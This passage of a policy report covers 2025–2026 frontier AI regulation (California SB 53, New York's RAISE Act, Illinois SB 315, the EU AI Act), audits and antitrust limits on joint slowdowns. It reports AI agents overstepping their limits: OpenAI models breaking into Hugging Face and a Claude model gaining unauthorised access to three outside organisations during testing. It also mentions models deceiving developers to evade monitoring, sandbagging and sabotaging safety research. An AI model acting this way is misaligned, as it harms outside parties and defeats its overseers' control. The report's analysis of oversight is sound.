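Some people think the warnings are a sales pitch, because a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. Critics of OpenAI thought the same about its warnings over GPT-2 in 2019. Nolan pointed out in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public while warning about their technology. President Trump described the calls for a slowdown as a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China. An antitrust suit filed in September alleges that the labs' public support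 for slowing down amounts to an illegal agreement among competitors.

This suspicion is more reasonable about chief executives than about their staff. EconoTimes reported that Wedbush, an investment firm, didn't expect Amodei's November essay to change Anthropic's revenue or computing needs much in the near term, so the essay may have cost the company little. The delay that came with it is harder to dismiss as marketing, since a lab that stops training for weeks gives its rivals time to catch up. It is also difficult to see what Coxon or Zarkesh gained commercially by attacking a company as it prepared to go public or just after it did.

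Zarkesh thinks criticism and example work only where labs trust each other. He wrote that it is "difficult to lead them by example" once you have alienated the people you hope to influence. The collapse of the plan for OpenAI and Anthropic to test each other's models supports his view. But Altman quickly copied Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators, and OpenAI didn't need to trust Anthropic to see that the promise was popular. xAI likewise published its first system card soon after two rival researchers attacked the company, though pressure from the press and an overdue framework may also have contributed. Distrust seems to matter most when a lab would have to give something up without being able to see what its rival is doing.

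Researchers could test these views by recording every public criticism that lab employees make of a lab's safety conduct. For each one, they would note the date, the critic's employer, the exact fault, whether the employer had the same fault, and whether the criticized lab fixed it. If rivals enforce standards, labs should be more likely to fix faults that rivals name than similar faults that nobody mentions. If competition drives the criticism, it should cluster around launches and share sales, and it should rarely concern faults that the critics' own employers share. Barak's attack on Grok 4, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, would be evidence for the competition explanation, and Marks's posts of September 2026 would be evidence against it. If labs' responses depend on trust, labs that already cooperate should respond better to each other than to hostile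 rivals.

Judging the dismissals requires other evidence, such as how much access OpenAI gives METR and similar groups over the next year and whether its safety staff still speak to them without a lawyer present. The House Democrats asked for more direct evidence: what the three researchers shared and with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI has dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside safety groups. Full answers would show whether OpenAI was enforcing an ordinary confidentiality rule or punishing people for working with its critics.

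## Law and government take up the norms, September 2025 to December 2026

Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after the launch and faced nothing worse than bad publicity. A large developer that did the same with a big enough model today could be fined in California. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on AI models since August 2026.

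### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law settles several arguments that the voluntary promises had left open.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. This computing threshold is harder to dispute than "current industry frontier", the phrase OpenAI relied on to release GPT-4.1 without a system card. But labs often keep their training computation secret, so outsiders may not know which models the law covers. The threshold also excludes small models, even if they have a dangerous skill.

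SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A system card counts if it contains the required information. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The law makes no exception for previews or releases limited to paid subscribers, so Google's defence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "experimental" would probably fail.

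A large developer must summarise in its report its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Google was slow to disclose this last detail for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developer can black out trade secrets and security details, but it must say what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

SpaceXAI's model card for Grok 4.5 is dated six days after the model's release. Under these rules, the delay looks like a breach if the model is above the computing threshold and the company published nothing else that met the requirement.

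The law is much less specific about testing. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses third parties, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use. The state doesn't choose the thresholds or the tests. The law also limits "catastrophic risk" to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons, a crime or cyberattack that a model carries out without human supervision, or a model that escapes control.

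Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. Developers also have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

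The law's whistleblower protections cover staff whose job is to assess or manage such incidents. They can report evidence of a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their punishment, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished them anyway. The permitted recipients don't include outside evaluators such as METR, so this part of the law would not have protected whatever OpenAI's three dismissed researchers told METR.

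### Four sets of rules

New York's version is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can now cost a company up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Unlike California, New York has a new office within its Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

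The New York legislature had originally required outside audits too, but negotiators quietly removed the requirement after months of heavy industry influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Illinois then became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). One law firm dates the signing to 7 July. Technology companies lobbied hard against the bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them.

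The EU's 2024 AI Act covers far more than frontier models. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies can show that they comply by signing and following the Code of Practice, or by other means.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
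|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Main targets | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Same revenue threshold | Large frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Testing | Catastrophic risks, under the company's own framework | Close to California's | Close to California's | Model evaluations, including adversarial tests, and assessment of systemic risks |
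| Publication | Framework, plus a report by the day of release | Safety plan and transparency reports | Framework | Summary of training content; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where needed |
| Sent to a regulator | Internal-use summaries every three months; serious incidents within 15 days or 24 hours | Incidents within 72 hours | Reports modelled on California's | Under the Code, a framework and a model report around the time of release; serious incidents |
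| Outside audit | No | No | Yes, every year | No, but the Code usually calls for outside evaluators |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* is the source for New York's 72-hour rule, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the Illinois dates and penalties.

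The American fines are small for companies of this size. For a lab with $20 billion in yearly sales, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $600 million. California could seek a penalty for each violation, but SB 53 doesn't say how to count them, so using a model without a required safeguard for 30 days might be one violation or 30. A lab that expects to gain far more than $1 million by launching early has little financial reason to wait. Labs probably worry more about the embarrassment of losing to the state in court and what they would have to reveal during the case.

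### When breaking a promise breaks the law

The largest change in SB 53 is that a company can now be fined for breaking its own framework. Before 2026, a lab that did so faced only criticism. Only the attorney general can sue a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". A large developer also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.

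The law punishes labs that break their promises, but it still lets them promise little or weaken promises they have already made. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic could therefore withdraw its pledge to pause. OpenAI can likewise keep a clause that depends on its rivals' conduct.

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks and concerned how to interpret OpenAI's safety framework. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated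 California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both sides.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests, and that its Safety Advisory Group agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the system card released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, wrote that after reading the documents "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

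The Midas Project also challenged the claim about autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on proxies, and the group pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. This seems the stronger part of the complaint. When OpenAI couldn't rule out in August that Astra had reached a dangerous level of hacking ability, it took precautions as if the model had, but in February it treated uncertain evidence about autonomy as a reason not to add safeguards.

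The ambiguity defence is harder to judge. SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, so OpenAI could rely on that if the state accused it of misleading the public, but not if the state accused it of failing to follow its framework. A court would have to decide what the framework meant, and SB 53 has no rule on whether an unclear sentence counts against the company that wrote it. If courts let companies choose the meaning afterwards, vague drafting would protect them well. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by rewriting the sentence before the launch.

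California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and there is no public sign that the state acted on the complaint. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

### The agent break-ins

The summer's break-ins by AI agents put more strain on the new laws. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the European Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July.

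SB 53 may not have required either company to report anything. Most of its definition of a critical safety incident depends on death, injury or a catastrophe. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring it out. A break-in that happened during a hacking test and hurt nobody could easily fall outside the definition.

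In August, OpenAI asked California to go further by requiring stronger security and monitoring for serious incidents while companies train and test models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that the company had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that such rules could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, but might also be necessary. OpenAI had also raised the costs to small companies when it opposed state rules in 2025. Keeping the $500 million threshold would limit this protection, because most start-ups would be exempt.

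State officials focused more on OpenAI's conduct than on its proposals. On 3 August a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from the company, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). California opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident that month. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that the state had served a subpoena on 29 September.

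In mid-November California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Associated Press' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes accusations of deceptive safety claims and of public nuisance, an old legal doctrine that lets a government sue over conduct that harms the community. No court has ruled on these allegations, but the suit shows that a state can challenge what happens inside a lab before any release, without first having to find that the lab broke a commitment in its safety framework.

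### What the EU can do, and whether it covers testing

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks the office covers. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, and on 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models.

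The AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine the provider. In an urgent case with a risk of serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formally opening proceedings, if it has initial evidence of a breach. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out these procedures.

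OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered external evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

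On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act doesn't apply. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Several lawyers made this argument in October. If they are right, the EU can regulate finished models but has little power over testing, which is when these agents did their damage.

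People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this reading some support, because it requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the models' "development", as well as from their sale and use. It would be odd if that duty didn't cover anything that happens during development. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but neither company meant to test its agents on outsiders' systems, so it is unclear whether that exception applies to an accident.

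The Commission would have an easier case if it could tie the break-ins to a model already on sale, for example by showing that the same weak monitoring affected both. Otherwise the EU's courts may have to decide what counts as research.

### Washington's attempt to override the states

The federal government has mostly tried to limit state AI laws. In November 2025 some members of Congress wanted to add a provision to the annual defence bill overriding these laws, and 36 state attorneys general signed a letter opposing it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome national standard". New York Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the RAISE Act soon afterwards, according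 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

An executive order can't repeal a state law, but agencies can ask a court to strike one down, and Congress can pass a federal law that replaces it. By its own terms, SB 53 gives way to such a federal law. There was no sign of one by early December 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argued in July that California, New York and Illinois had in effect created a national framework. That is roughly right, since a lab is unlikely to write separate safety frameworks for three states.

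The White House chose voluntary commitments instead. On 29 September 2026 AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" here means all AI, because an executive order of the same day directed federal agencies to use the term that way, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

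The companies will therefore choose auditors a month before they know the standards. An auditor can use that month to learn how a company works, but a company that picks its auditor first can also influence what the auditor looks for. The accord is voluntary, like the promises of 2023, but goes further by asking for someone to check the companies' work. It should produce auditors a year before Illinois requires them.

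### What an auditor would need

Unlike most outside testers so far, an auditor checks the company's own claims and practices by reading internal records and interviewing staff. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from requiring companies to document their processes to requiring them to show that the processes work.

The Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework. With a framework like SpaceXAI's, which has no figures for its thresholds, an auditor could confirm that the company held the required meetings but not whether a model was below the threshold. A stronger audit would also compare the company with an outside standard, which is why the federal minimum standards matter.

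The EU's implementing regulation provides for much more access than Apollo had in its few days with Astra. It lets the Commission request everything a company's own employees can use, including the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. The company must not restrict that access in ways that undermine the evaluation. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which is a sensible precaution because a lab that can watch the tests could train its next model to pass them.

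Independence is harder to ensure, since the people who know most about testing frontier models tend to work with the labs. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation doesn't automatically disqualify groups with ties to the labs. A strict ban might leave the Commission with only evaluators who had never had access to an unreleased model.

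In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposed four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much an audit can prove. The levels range from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. An auditor at the lowest level might read a lab's monitoring policy and a sample of its logs, but would have to trust that the logs were complete. To catch a lab that deletes the worst entries, the auditor would need a separate record that the lab couldn't alter.

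Calling every company "audited" would hide these differences. If the six companies in the White House accord each hire an auditor by the end of December, the useful question will be what each auditor is allowed to see and publish.

### Antitrust and a joint slowdown

Labs could try to agree among themselves to slow down, but competition law limits what rivals can agree on. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over their leaders' public support for a slowdown. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

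The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The subscribers must show an agreement, and similar speeches by several chief executives don't prove one. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government to regulate them, even if the regulation would reduce competition. Much of what the labs' leaders said in public was a request for regulation, so the suit looks weak unless evidence of a private deal emerges.

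An actual agreement to slow down would carry much more antitrust risk. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court would not accept the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Labs that privately agreed to delay their models would be making much the same argument. A shared limit on how capable models may become, which Altman and Brockman have proposed, would raise the same problem unless a law required it.

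Most of the labs' earlier cooperation carries less legal risk. Labs can usually develop common tests, warn each other about a jailbreak or a security flaw, and test each other's released models, provided they don't use the contact to exchange information about prices or launch plans. The legal test weighs a project's benefits against any harm to competition, and better safety testing is an obvious benefit. A lab can also pause alone, as Anthropic did in November, because a company's independent decision isn't an agreement.

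Conditional promises carry more antitrust risk, because a lab that announces it will slow down if its rivals do is making something close to an offer. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a seller of newspaper advertising inserts, for using a public call with investors to invite its rival to stop competing on price. A safety pledge is very different from price-fixing, but a careful lawyer would notice the similarity.

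A formal antitrust exemption would remove the doubt, though it could also protect deals that have little to do with safety. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for joint testing, which already seems lawful, but a joint slowdown would require a law that orders or permits it.
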